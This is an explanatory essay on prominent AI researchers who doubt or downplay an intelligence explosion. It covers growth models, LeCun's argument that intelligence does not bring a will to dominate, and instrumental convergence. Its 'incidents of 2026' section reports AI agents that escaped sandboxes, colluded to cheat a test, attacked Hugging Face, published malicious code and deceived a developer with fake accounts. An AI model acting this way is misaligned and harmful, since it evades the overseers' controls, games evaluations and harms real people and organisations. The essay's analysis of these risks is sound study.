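# Senior AI figures who dismiss or play down the intelligence explosion

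## What an intelligence explosion is, and five ways of doubting it

In an intelligence explosion, artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve AI, so that capability grows at an accelerating rate and ends up far beyond the human level. The idea dates from 1965 but stayed speculative for decades because no machine could do AI research. The leading AI companies are now trying to automate that research, and how fast AI would then improve has become a practical question for governments. Some of the best-known people in the field think the prospect is overblown, distant or badly described. Five of them have led AI work at major companies: Yann LeCun at Meta, Andrew Ng at Google, Andrej Karpathy at Tesla, Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman at Microsoft. They doubt different things, and comparing their doubts requires some definitions and a little arithmetic.

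### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been a statistician on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Its successor could do the same, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

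Most of this follows from the definition, except for "unquestionably". Even if a machine can design a better one, we don't know how much better it will be, how long the design will take, or whether the next improvement will be harder to find. Suppose the first machine builds a successor 10 percent better, which builds one 5 percent better, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Self-improvement never stops, but the total gain levels off at about 21 percent.

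The philosopher David Thorstad focuses on this gap in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). ("Singularity" is another common name for the outcome.) He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level, and disputes only the predicted growth. Exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at regular intervals, is often slower than it sounds. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Most writers who expect an explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking until the quantity becomes infinite at a definite date. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

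Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs far better evidence than its defenders have given. He seems right about the burden of proof. But he published his paper before AI systems wrote most of the code at the companies that build them, so he could not consider some of the evidence now available.

### The terms

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the work that produces better AI, which then does that work better. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in the 2000s, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) states the core requirement, which is that the system must expand its capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task. A chess program that gets stronger by playing itself doesn't qualify, because being good at chess doesn't help it write chess programs.

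Researchers use the phrase "self-improvement" much more loosely than that. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, finds it applied to everything from a chatbot revising its own answer to systems that carry out AI research on their own. Even the strict sense does not require one program to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole laboratory of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers. It also cautions that a growing AI share of the research does not by itself show that a sustained loop exists.

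Recursive self-improvement may speed up or fade away, and an intelligence explosion is the case where it speeds up a lot. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper focuses on an explosion driven by software alone, because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while making better chips requires factories that take years to build.

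Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do about everything a person can do, though definitions vary by speaker. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition of superintelligence, a system more capable than large organizations of humans. It describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power, a new paradigm, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement. The routes can run in parallel, but only recursive improvement is the loop that Good described. Someone can therefore expect superintelligence and still consistently doubt the intelligence explosion.

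A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days, weeks or months. Gradualism is the view that human-level and superhuman AI will arrive through many small steps, with time to correct mistakes. The blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a testable version of gradualism from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would complete a doubling in four years before it ever doubled in a single year.

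Even a gradualist of this kind expects the world economy to double within a single year at some point, and Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky replied that progress can follow a smooth curve on the right graph and still take everybody by surprise. The essay illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while its later rise from 66 to 200, also in a single year, transforms society.

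### A model of the loop

A small model shows what separates an explosion from a fizzle. Let A stand for AI capability and I for all the research done so far, and suppose that

A = I^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research, or how many times capability doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research quadruples capability. If r is 0.5, doubling it multiplies capability by about 1.4.

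Now let AI take over the research entirely, so that I grows at rate A. When A doubles, research proceeds twice as fast. But the next doubling of A also needs more research than the last one did, by a factor of 2^(1/r). Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the change in the doubling time: each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the model gives these figures:

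| r | Successive doubling times, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 … | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 … | 75 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 … | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 … | 1,023 years |

At r = 2 the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 41 months, which is the hyperbolic curve again. At r = 1 growth is exponential, fast but with a constant doubling time. At r = 0.5 progress continues despite diminishing returns. Capability rises by the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking fraction of the existing total.

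Economists use a slightly more general version. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β) × E^λ. E is current research effort, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how well extra researchers add to each other's work instead of duplicating it. The returns r equal λ/β. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). This rises with A only if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1. The simple model is the case where λ is 1.

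Human-level intelligence is not part of this condition. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the general point that self-amplifying progress begins when the feedback becomes strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research, whatever the AI's level of intelligence. The feedback could therefore fade even if the AI were as good as any human researcher.

The model leaves out a lot, and most of the omissions make its forecasts too fast. It omits the experiments that AI research needs, which use computing power. Epoch AI warns that the model overstates the case for an explosion if better software does not greatly reduce the computing power those experiments need. Experiments and training also take time. Frontier training runs can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, while at r = 2 the sixth doubling and every later one would take less than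 three months. Developers could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an AI model they have already trained, but nobody knows how far that approach can go.

The model leaves out tasks that AI cannot yet do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes them, and its long-run result depends on whichever is slower, the growth of effective computing power or the rate at which the shrinking set of human-only tasks stops holding research back. A few tasks that are hard to automate can therefore keep the loop below the threshold.

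The model also assumes that r stays constant forever, and there is no reason to expect that. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite natural systems, frictions usually turn hyperbolic growth into an S-shaped curve well before the singularity. Thorstad gives a good example, a well-known 1960 model of world population that fitted the past and projected an infinite number of people by 2026. Still, an S-curve can rise very far before it flattens, and nobody knows where it would flatten for AI.

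The model also leaves out growth in the stock of computers. Companies are adding to that stock quickly, which would speed the loop up rather than slow it down. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attributes much of the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models.

### The five people and their claims

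| Person | Earlier posts | Post in 2026 | Claim about the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta | Executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up; professor at New York University | It cannot happen suddenly |
| Andrew Ng | Founding head of the Google Brain research team; chief scientist at Baidu | Head of DeepLearning.AI, which teaches AI online, and of AI Fund, which builds start-ups | It is too remote to worry about |
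| Andrej Karpathy | Founding member of OpenAI; director of AI at Tesla; founder of Eureka Labs | Researcher at Anthropic | It has been under way for centuries and stays smooth |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI | Chief executive of Safe Superintelligence | An undiscovered idea must come first |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder of DeepMind and of Inflection AI | Chief executive of Microsoft AI | It may be possible and should be restrained |

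Karpathy, who describes the intelligence explosion as long under way and gradual, now has a job that could help speed it up. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to work on pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training a model. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« Je rejoins Anthropic »*, described the assignment as getting Claude to work on itself. In July Karpathy denied a rumour that he had already left, as 杨 reported in *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职* (2026).

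A person can consistently accept any one of the five claims and reject the others. LeCun's claim is about speed. Ruling out a sudden jump does not rule out an explosion, because in the table of doubling times, growth at r = 1.2 accelerates throughout but still takes more than six years to produce a thousandfold gain. Ng's claim is about when an explosion might happen and what deserves attention now, but an explosion a century away could still be abrupt.

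In Karpathy's reading of the record, people have long used their tools to build better tools, AI continues the process, and the overall curve shows no break. In the terms of the model, something keeps the doubling time roughly constant. The computer scientist Boaz Barak similarly argued in a 2017 blog post that science already speeds itself up, with computer simulations helping physicists and quantum physics helping engineers build computers. But Barak expected the acceleration to continue.

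Barak also separated two fears that people tend to conflate: that AI will build ever better AI, and that it will then treat humans badly. This matters especially for LeCun, because he argues against both. Even if AI had no wish to dominate anyone, the doubling times would be the same.

Because the claims are independent, evidence against one may not count against another. A reliable measurement of r well above 1 would be evidence against Karpathy's smooth curve. It would have little bearing on Ng's view of when AI will be able to do all the research, because the model starts from the point when it can.

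Sutskever does not deny the explosion, and his company, Safe Superintelligence, plans to build superintelligence. He claims that if current methods cannot produce an AI that learns and does research as well as people do, the loop cannot close until somebody finds what is missing. After that, r could have any value. The delay might even make the takeoff quicker, since there would already be many computers to run the new idea on.

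Suleyman is even further from denial. He was still CEO of Microsoft AI in November (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*). In June he said that superintelligence was near, according to Llopart (2026, *Microsoft AI asegura que la superinteligencia está cerca*). In September he warned that Anthropic's way of training Claude could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). He is arguing about what companies ought to build, which would be pointless if he thought uncontrollable AI could not exist.

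## The conceptual argument that intelligence does not bring a will to dominate

LeCun's best-known reason for staying calm about superintelligence is conceptual. He thinks that people who expect clever machines to seize power are wrongly attributing a trait of primates to intelligence in general. This argument does not depend on how fast AI improves. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made it in September 2019 in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, an essay for Scientific American. LeCun repeated much of it in 2024 on Lex Fridman's podcast, and *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* quotes the conversation at length.

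### The argument

Put together, the two versions come to this:

1. The drive to dominate comes from evolution, which built it into social species such as humans, chimpanzees, baboons and wolves. Orangutans, which live mostly alone, are almost as intelligent as people and lack it.
2. AI systems do not go through natural selection, so they don't acquire a survival instinct or an urge to rule in that way.
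3. Intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply them. People choose an AI's goals.
4. Even among humans, those who seek power are rarely the cleverest.
5. So an AI could be far more intelligent than any person without seeking power over anyone.

The argument does show that intelligence need not bring a will to dominate, and many of the people most worried about AI accept this. Nick Bostrom, for example, argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. But Zador and LeCun go further. They claim that an AI would not want to take over the world, and predict that even in the worst case robots will "remain under our command". This stronger claim also assumes that people will succeed in giving AI the goals they intend, and that power would not be useful for achieving those goals.

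The evidence from animals is weaker than it sounds. The essay mentions that male orangutans sometimes fight over females and that male elephants often fight for dominance, and it attributes this to testosterone. On the podcast, LeCun said simply that orangutans lack the drive. The difference matters little to the argument, since one intelligent creature without ambition would show that intelligence does not require it.

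The remark about clever people is a weaker argument, because humans have wiped out other species by clearing land for crops, with no wish to rule them. On the podcast, LeCun considered the parallel worry that AI might eliminate people simply because it didn't care about them. He called it "preposterous", saying that AI will not be a species that competes with us and will have no desire to dominate. His answer doesn't address how an AI with no such desire would treat people if it were indifferent to them.

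The premise about natural selection is true, but training also favours some behaviours over others. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who want things. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and developers adjust it according to its scores, strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If gaining extra access or resources tends to raise the score, training will favour doing so, even if nobody designed the model to seek them.

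### What it leaves open about the explosion

Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that an intelligence explosion need not be dangerous. One could still occur, because a perfectly obedient machine could do AI research just as well. LeCun also holds that a hard takeoff is impossible, but he gives engineering reasons for that.

LeCun's argument about drives connects to the intelligence explosion in one small way. Some theorists expect a capable AI to improve itself unprompted, because greater ability helps with nearly any task. If LeCun is right, a loop of self-improvement is less likely to start this way, but the leading laboratories are trying to start one on purpose.

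LeCun's account of how AI becomes harmless depends on there being no fast intelligence explosion. He told Fridman that intelligent machines will begin at about the level of a cat or a parrot, and that their builders will add guardrails as they make them smarter and correct the guardrails that turn out wrong. This takes time between generations, and a fast explosion would leave very little. LeCun therefore can't use the harmlessness of AI to rule out an explosion.

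### Objective-driven AI

LeCun does not say that today's chatbots are safe by design, and in the 2024 interview he agreed with his critics that large language models "are not controllable". Developers fine-tune a model on sample questions and answers, but these cover a tiny fraction of what people might type, and a prompt unlike any of them can produce nonsense.

His alternative is what he calls objective-driven AI. At its centre is a world model, which takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts the state that would follow. The system uses it to imagine many sequences of actions, gives each imagined outcome a number, and carries out the sequence with the lowest number. In simplified notation, with s for the state and a for the action at each step, it predicts

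s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

and then picks the actions that minimise

task cost + guardrail costs

In LeCun's favourite example, the task cost might be the distance left to Paris. The guardrail costs rise when a plan breaks a rule. His sample rules are to obey humans, and not to obey them if that would hurt other humans. Because the system searches for a plan every time it acts, the guardrails affect every decision, whereas fine-tuning only makes good behaviour more likely.

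Much of this had not been built when LeCun described it. He said that nobody knows how to train a machine to learn layers of planning. A traveller going from New York to Paris, for example, breaks the trip into getting to the airport and catching a plane, then breaks the first part into finding a taxi, taking the lift and standing up from the chair. LeCun also offered no proof of safety. He said that some guardrails would fail and engineers would fix them. Elsewhere in the interview, he said that a planner of this kind can go wrong because its objective does not express what people actually want or because its world model makes false predictions. Either fault would disable a guardrail, since a rule against harming people does nothing if, for instance, the system fails to foresee the harm.

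### Instrumental convergence

The main reply to LeCun is that an AI could seek power without a drive for it, if power helps with its task. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve their own abilities and keep their goals from changing. Bostrom developed the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many different final goals lead to the same intermediate aims, pursued as means to those goals.

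Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, made this argument to LeCun in 2019 in the comments under LeCun's Facebook post about the essay. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot can press a button that switches off the human. Russell said the robot will press the button without any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, and he called this "a simple mathematical observation".

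Let the coffee be worth 1, and let p be the probability that the human switches the robot off before it gets the coffee. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it presses the button, its expected reward is 1, which is larger whenever p is above 0.

Bengio asked LeCun to respond to the argument that a robot sent to fetch coffee would try to survive so that it could finish the task. LeCun raised five objections. He said the robot would lose its interest in survival once it had delivered the coffee. He said one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards, and "rather incompetent" to leave no way of adding safeguards later. He also argued that any machine is physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses far less intelligent than they are, and that a machine specialised in stopping a rogue AI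 would beat it, given similar computing power.

Most of these replies can be added to Russell's calculation as two terms. Let c be a guardrail's penalty for disabling a human, and q the chance that doing so backfires because people or defending machines fight back. Pressing the button is now worth 1 − q − c, so the robot does it only if p is greater than q + c. If p is 1 percent, a modest penalty is enough to prevent it. Russell's conclusion holds for the robot he defined, where q and c are both zero, but LeCun is right that nobody has to build that robot.

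Zador also objected that killing people is a correct but unnatural solution to the robot's problem, like solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638. He said an all-powerful robot could just as well put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody can switch off, but neither man dwelt on the point.

A penalty on harming humans does not rule out the forcefield, which harms no one. Designers would have to foresee every such workaround or find one rule that covers them all. Richard Mallah, another participant, doubted that anyone could write in all the caveats, and expected commercial pressure to lead companies to deploy AI before it was safe enough.

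LeCun compared the worry to a fear of cars without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave them out. He had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell used this as a counterexample, pointing out that Facebook stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, and that it had given that objective to a system connected to billions of people. LeCun found this unremarkable because side effects appear and people correct them.

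His case therefore rests on correction, but Omohundro's list includes a tendency to resist it, since a machine that lets people change its goal will be less likely to achieve its current one. Bengio raised a version of this problem when he suggested that a sufficiently intelligent system might foil attempts to set its objectives. LeCun proposed using an equally powerful AI to set them, much as some image generators learn from a second network that judges their output. Bengio replied that such learned judges tend to be biased, and that training against a fixed one does not work.

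Both sides made concessions. LeCun accepted that good objectives are hard to design, and that people must be able to update a machine's incentives because nobody can predict every effect of a fixed set. He also granted that instrumental subgoals exist, though he thought them much weaker than built-in drives. Zador agreed that aligning AI with human values is important and unsolved. Bengio allowed that people have far more control over a machine's objectives than over each other's, and that a solution might well be found. Russell conceded the least. He acknowledged that Facebook had managed to reset its objective, and he limited his warning to machines that optimise a fixed, known objective. He wanted machines that are uncertain about what people value and so avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear.

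Bengio suspected that some of the disagreement remained because LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem and Russell would not. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who blogs as turntrout, thought that everyone had missed the real question of how likely it is, given what we believe about an AI's objective and surroundings, that seeking power is its best strategy or that training will make it seek power. That seems right, since Russell's example and LeCun's brakes together show that the probability is somewhere between zero and one.

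Bengio has since come to disagree with LeCun. The two argued on opposite sides of the Munk Debate in 2023. In May 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported Bengio's warning about machines with "preservation goals" of their own.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2019 LeCun also argued that essentially no AI system was autonomous. He said systems were trained in advance and then carried out their task, with no way to deviate spontaneously. Until somebody had a design for an autonomous machine, he said, the debate was about "the sex of angels". This argument no longer holds, because AI agents now devise and carry out plans on real computer networks, sometimes on networks where they are unwanted.

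In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol in sandboxes isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in internal software and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had worked together on a message board to cheat on the test, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face to get the answers (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

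LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes his explanation: "Those agents are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do." He called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable".

He has good evidence for poor oversight. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. One of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. OpenAI had also switched off certain safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities. It concluded in its report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

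LeCun's claim that the agents did what OpenAI asked is harder to accept. OpenAI asked them to solve a test, set up controls to keep them offline, and calls their actions unintended. LeCun is right only if "asked" refers to the bare objective. In that case, the agents acted like Russell's coffee robot, which pursues its stated goal regardless of what is in the way. LeCun dismissed that robot in 2019 because he thought nobody would be foolish enough to build it without brakes. He may well be right in 2026 to blame the escape on foolish engineering, but his earlier argument assumed that engineers would not make such mistakes.

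Anthropic's own incidents support the two sides more evenly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. An outside partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. A wider search, which began with about 481 million transcripts, found no other case as serious.

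The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. The model found a setup document that named a nonexistent software package, and set out to publish a malicious package under that name, which required an account on a public software repository. It spent hours trying to create accounts and find cryptocurrency, according to Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*. According to Forkast, the money was for a phone number, but the model eventually found a free email provider instead, and the package ran on 15 real systems.

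Mythos 5 looked for money because it would help with the task, not because anyone had given it a desire for money. This is a small-scale example of the mechanism that Omohundro and Russell described. LeCun can fairly point out that Anthropic's findings describe a model focused on an exercise and contain no sign of a wish to rule anyone or of a hidden plan. The case fits well with Hinton's remark in September that the "main concern" of today's systems is to achieve whatever goal people give them. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his further warning that AI may derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, but the four incidents offer no direct evidence for that.

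In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a failure of operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. LeCun would presumably answer that these are language models, which he never thought controllable, and that objective-driven AI would behave better. But a planner whose world model wrongly represented its surroundings as a simulation would predict no harm to real people, so its guardrail would not constrain it. LeCun himself listed a false world model as a source of failure.

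An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) fits his explanation least well, because the institute had given Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a leak in the sandbox. This was its usual practice at the time. It had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people or organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic found no concealment in its own four incidents, but the same model deceived an outsider in this one.

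On 12 October, eleven days after the Fortune interview, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports two of his reasons: today's AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, and developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Neither reason is his argument that intelligence does not bring a will to dominate. The first protects people only until AI becomes clever enough, and in 2024 LeCun himself stressed how little fine-tuning can cover.

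LeCun's belief in gradual correction has some support. In the first three incidents that Anthropic disclosed, only the most recent model recognised that a target was real and stopped unprompted. Newer models also behaved better than Mythos 5 in the follow-up to the AISI incident, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training may have improved the models, which would mean that the cycle of error and repair LeCun describes is working. Or they may have become better at detecting tests, in which case their good behaviour may not carry over to real use.

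## The engineering argument that AI will advance step by step

LeCun is sure that engineers will have time to correct each generation of AI before the next one arrives. In April 2023, while arguing with Yudkowsky on Twitter, he called the hard takeoff scenario "utterly impossible", and he has defended that view with much the same engineering arguments ever since. Some of these arguments are good, but they mostly show that AI will improve in steps, and steps can follow one another very quickly.

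### The exchange of April 2023

LeCun had held this view for years. Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016) reproduces a Facebook post in which LeCun wrote, half-jokingly, that an AI takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes". The post already used the example of a car without brakes, with a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off. LeCun thought the risk, if there was any, was a few decades away.

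In 2023 he cited corporations, which the law keeps in check, as a precedent for controlling something more capable than a person. Yudkowsky replied that groups of people are much stronger than individuals but not much cleverer. A crowd with spears would overrun a lone defender, he said, but Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a huge team that chose its moves together. Yudkowsky doubted that all of Meta's employees combined were more brilliant than the mathematician John von Neumann in every respect.

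Most work is easier to divide than choosing a chess move, and companies outdo individuals at many mental tasks, such as designing an airliner. But the reply still weakens the precedent. Company law had centuries to develop, and the companies it governs make decisions at roughly human speed. LeCun assumed that lawmakers and engineers would have a similar chance to adapt to AI.

LeCun also said that, at worst, nobody would find a way to make such machines safe, and so nobody would deploy them. One commenter on a transcript of the exchange had some sympathy for LeCun, because Yudkowsky's picture of an extreme takeoff seemed crazy. But the commenter considered even that very unlikely rather than "utterly impossible". LeCun also seemed to be ruling out takeoffs that last for months, which the commenter gave a more than 10 percent chance. The commenter's criticism seems fair. Engineering experience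 can show that a sudden leap is improbable, but to call it impossible, LeCun would need to identify a barrier that no design could get past.

### Why LeCun expects steps

His fullest explanation is in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from 7 March 2024. He said that human-level AI is "not going to be an event" in which somebody discovers a secret, turns on a machine and has it. A machine would need to learn from video how the world works, remember what it learns, reason, and plan at several levels of detail. These are separate research problems, and getting the solutions to work together in one system is another. He expected this to take at least a decade and probably much more, partly because researchers will run into problems they can't yet see.

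That is a good argument against a single secret but a weaker one against a sudden change, because parts that achieve little separately may achieve a lot together. Yudkowsky's example, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, is the Wright brothers, who built the first aeroplane that could fly at all rather than enlarging one that had nearly worked. A machine with every ability on LeCun's list except planning might look disappointing until the day its planning worked.

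In January 2024 LeCun told TIME that researchers were still very far even from his first stage, a machine as clever as a cat. Yet he told Fridman that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, since orangutans are better than people at surviving in a forest. If he is right about that, no single ranking puts cats just below humans, and an AI can surpass people at some skills while remaining far behind a cat at others.

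LeCun spoke in Seoul on 12 October 2026 at an event that Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, identifies as the Global AI Leaders Seoul Dialogue. 金融界 (2026), in *图灵奖得主杨立昆*, reports him saying that AI can prove theorems while robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. 박 reports that he also said that day that today's AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. These exceptions matter because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so a machine could speed it up without ever understanding the physical world as well as a cat does.

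In Seoul LeCun also argued that AI evolves gradually in many fields at once, so an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule humanity. He had made a related argument to Fridman, that ideas spread quickly. Other groups reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, within three months, without detailed information. Employees take their knowledge with them when they change companies, and learning that something can be done persuades others to invest in doing it. LeCun therefore rejected the comparison with the Manhattan Project, in which one country got a decisive weapon first. For the same reason, he doesn't expect any rogue AI to be far ahead of the AIs that people use to stop it.

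The spread of ideas limits how far one laboratory can pull ahead of the rest, but not how fast they all move. Researchers who learn quickly from each other will probably make the whole field faster. The same lag also leaves a bigger gap when progress is faster. A lag of three months is unimportant if capability doubles every few years, but if it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable as the rest.

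Hardware is another obstacle. LeCun said in 2024 that a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI, draws between half a kilowatt and a kilowatt, while a human brain runs on about 25 watts. He thought it would take 100,000 to a million GPUs to match one brain. On those figures, an artificial brain would need between 50 megawatts and a gigawatt. Nobody could power millions of copies, which would slow an explosion considerably. But a very large data centre can draw that much power, so the estimate limits the number of such machines without ruling out the first. The brain may also be the wrong comparison, because AI systems already prove theorems with far fewer than a million GPUs.

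Physical experiments take time too. LeCun told Fridman that he could give a team of 50 experienced engineers precise instructions for a rocket engine, and they would still blow up a dozen before one worked. He was explaining why a chatbot's instructions don't make it easy to build a chemical weapon, but the point applies to anything physical, including robots and new kinds of chip. It applies less to software, where experiments run on computers, although large training runs can still take months.

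### Continuous, slow and correctable

When LeCun says progress will be gradual, he could mean it will be continuous, slow or correctable. If progress is continuous, each system is only a little better than the one before. If it is slow, it takes many years. If it is correctable, there is enough time to find and fix one system's faults before a much more capable system replaces it. Most of LeCun's evidence is about whether progress will be continuous, but his confidence about safety depends on progress being correctable.

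Suppose AI only ever improves in steps of 1 percent, and developers need 90 days to find and fix a serious fault.

| Time between 1 percent steps | Capability after a year (start = 1) | Capability after 90 days (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A month | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| A week | 1.68 | 1.14 |
| A day | 38 | 2.4 |

Progress is equally continuous in every row, because no step is larger than 1 percent. With monthly steps, the newest system is still nearly the same as the one that failed when the fix arrives, but with daily steps it is already more than twice as capable as the system the fix was designed for, and the fix may no longer work.

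Fridman raised the possibility that progress might be both gradual and rapid, and suggested that people would still be able to respond. LeCun answered that if Vladimir Putin, for example, built an AI to manipulate American voters, it would have to get past each voter's own AI assistant, which would be at least as clever and would treat its messages like spam. This is a reasonable way to deal with propaganda, but it assumes that defences improve as fast as attacks, which gradual progress alone doesn't guarantee.

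### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, whose forecast about the doubling of world output is the usual test of gradualism, thinks AI will advance continuously but doesn't expect it to advance slowly. He reasons that anyone who can build a remarkable machine could have built a slightly less remarkable one a bit earlier, and that the earlier one would already have been useful. But his forecast would come true if world output doubled over four years and then doubled again in the fifth. Output would then have quadrupled in five years, whereas at the present rate quadrupling takes about 50 years.

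He only partly accepts that mistakes could be corrected. He thinks people should get some warning and a chance to test AI systems slightly below the human level. But according to the essay on his debate with Yudkowsky, this scenario would also be muddled and hard to control, and the outcome would depend on competition among many governments and companies. Raemon, a reader quoted in the essay, found this potentially more frightening than a sudden takeoff, because the situation could change before anyone had time to carry out a plan for it.

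Yudkowsky also doubts that progress will be continuous. The GPT models illustrate his point that even a smooth curve can surprise people. Successive versions mostly followed the existing trend on a standard test of how well a model predicts text, but nobody could tell from the trend which score would make a model useful. Christiano answered that he would gladly make gradualist predictions about things people do care about, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it. He said Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thought those were the wrong ones.

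Yudkowsky's main example of a jump is human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second led to mathematics and spaceships. That second increase took about seven million years, or 1.4 percent of the time since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of AI's history, counted from the 1950s, is about a year.

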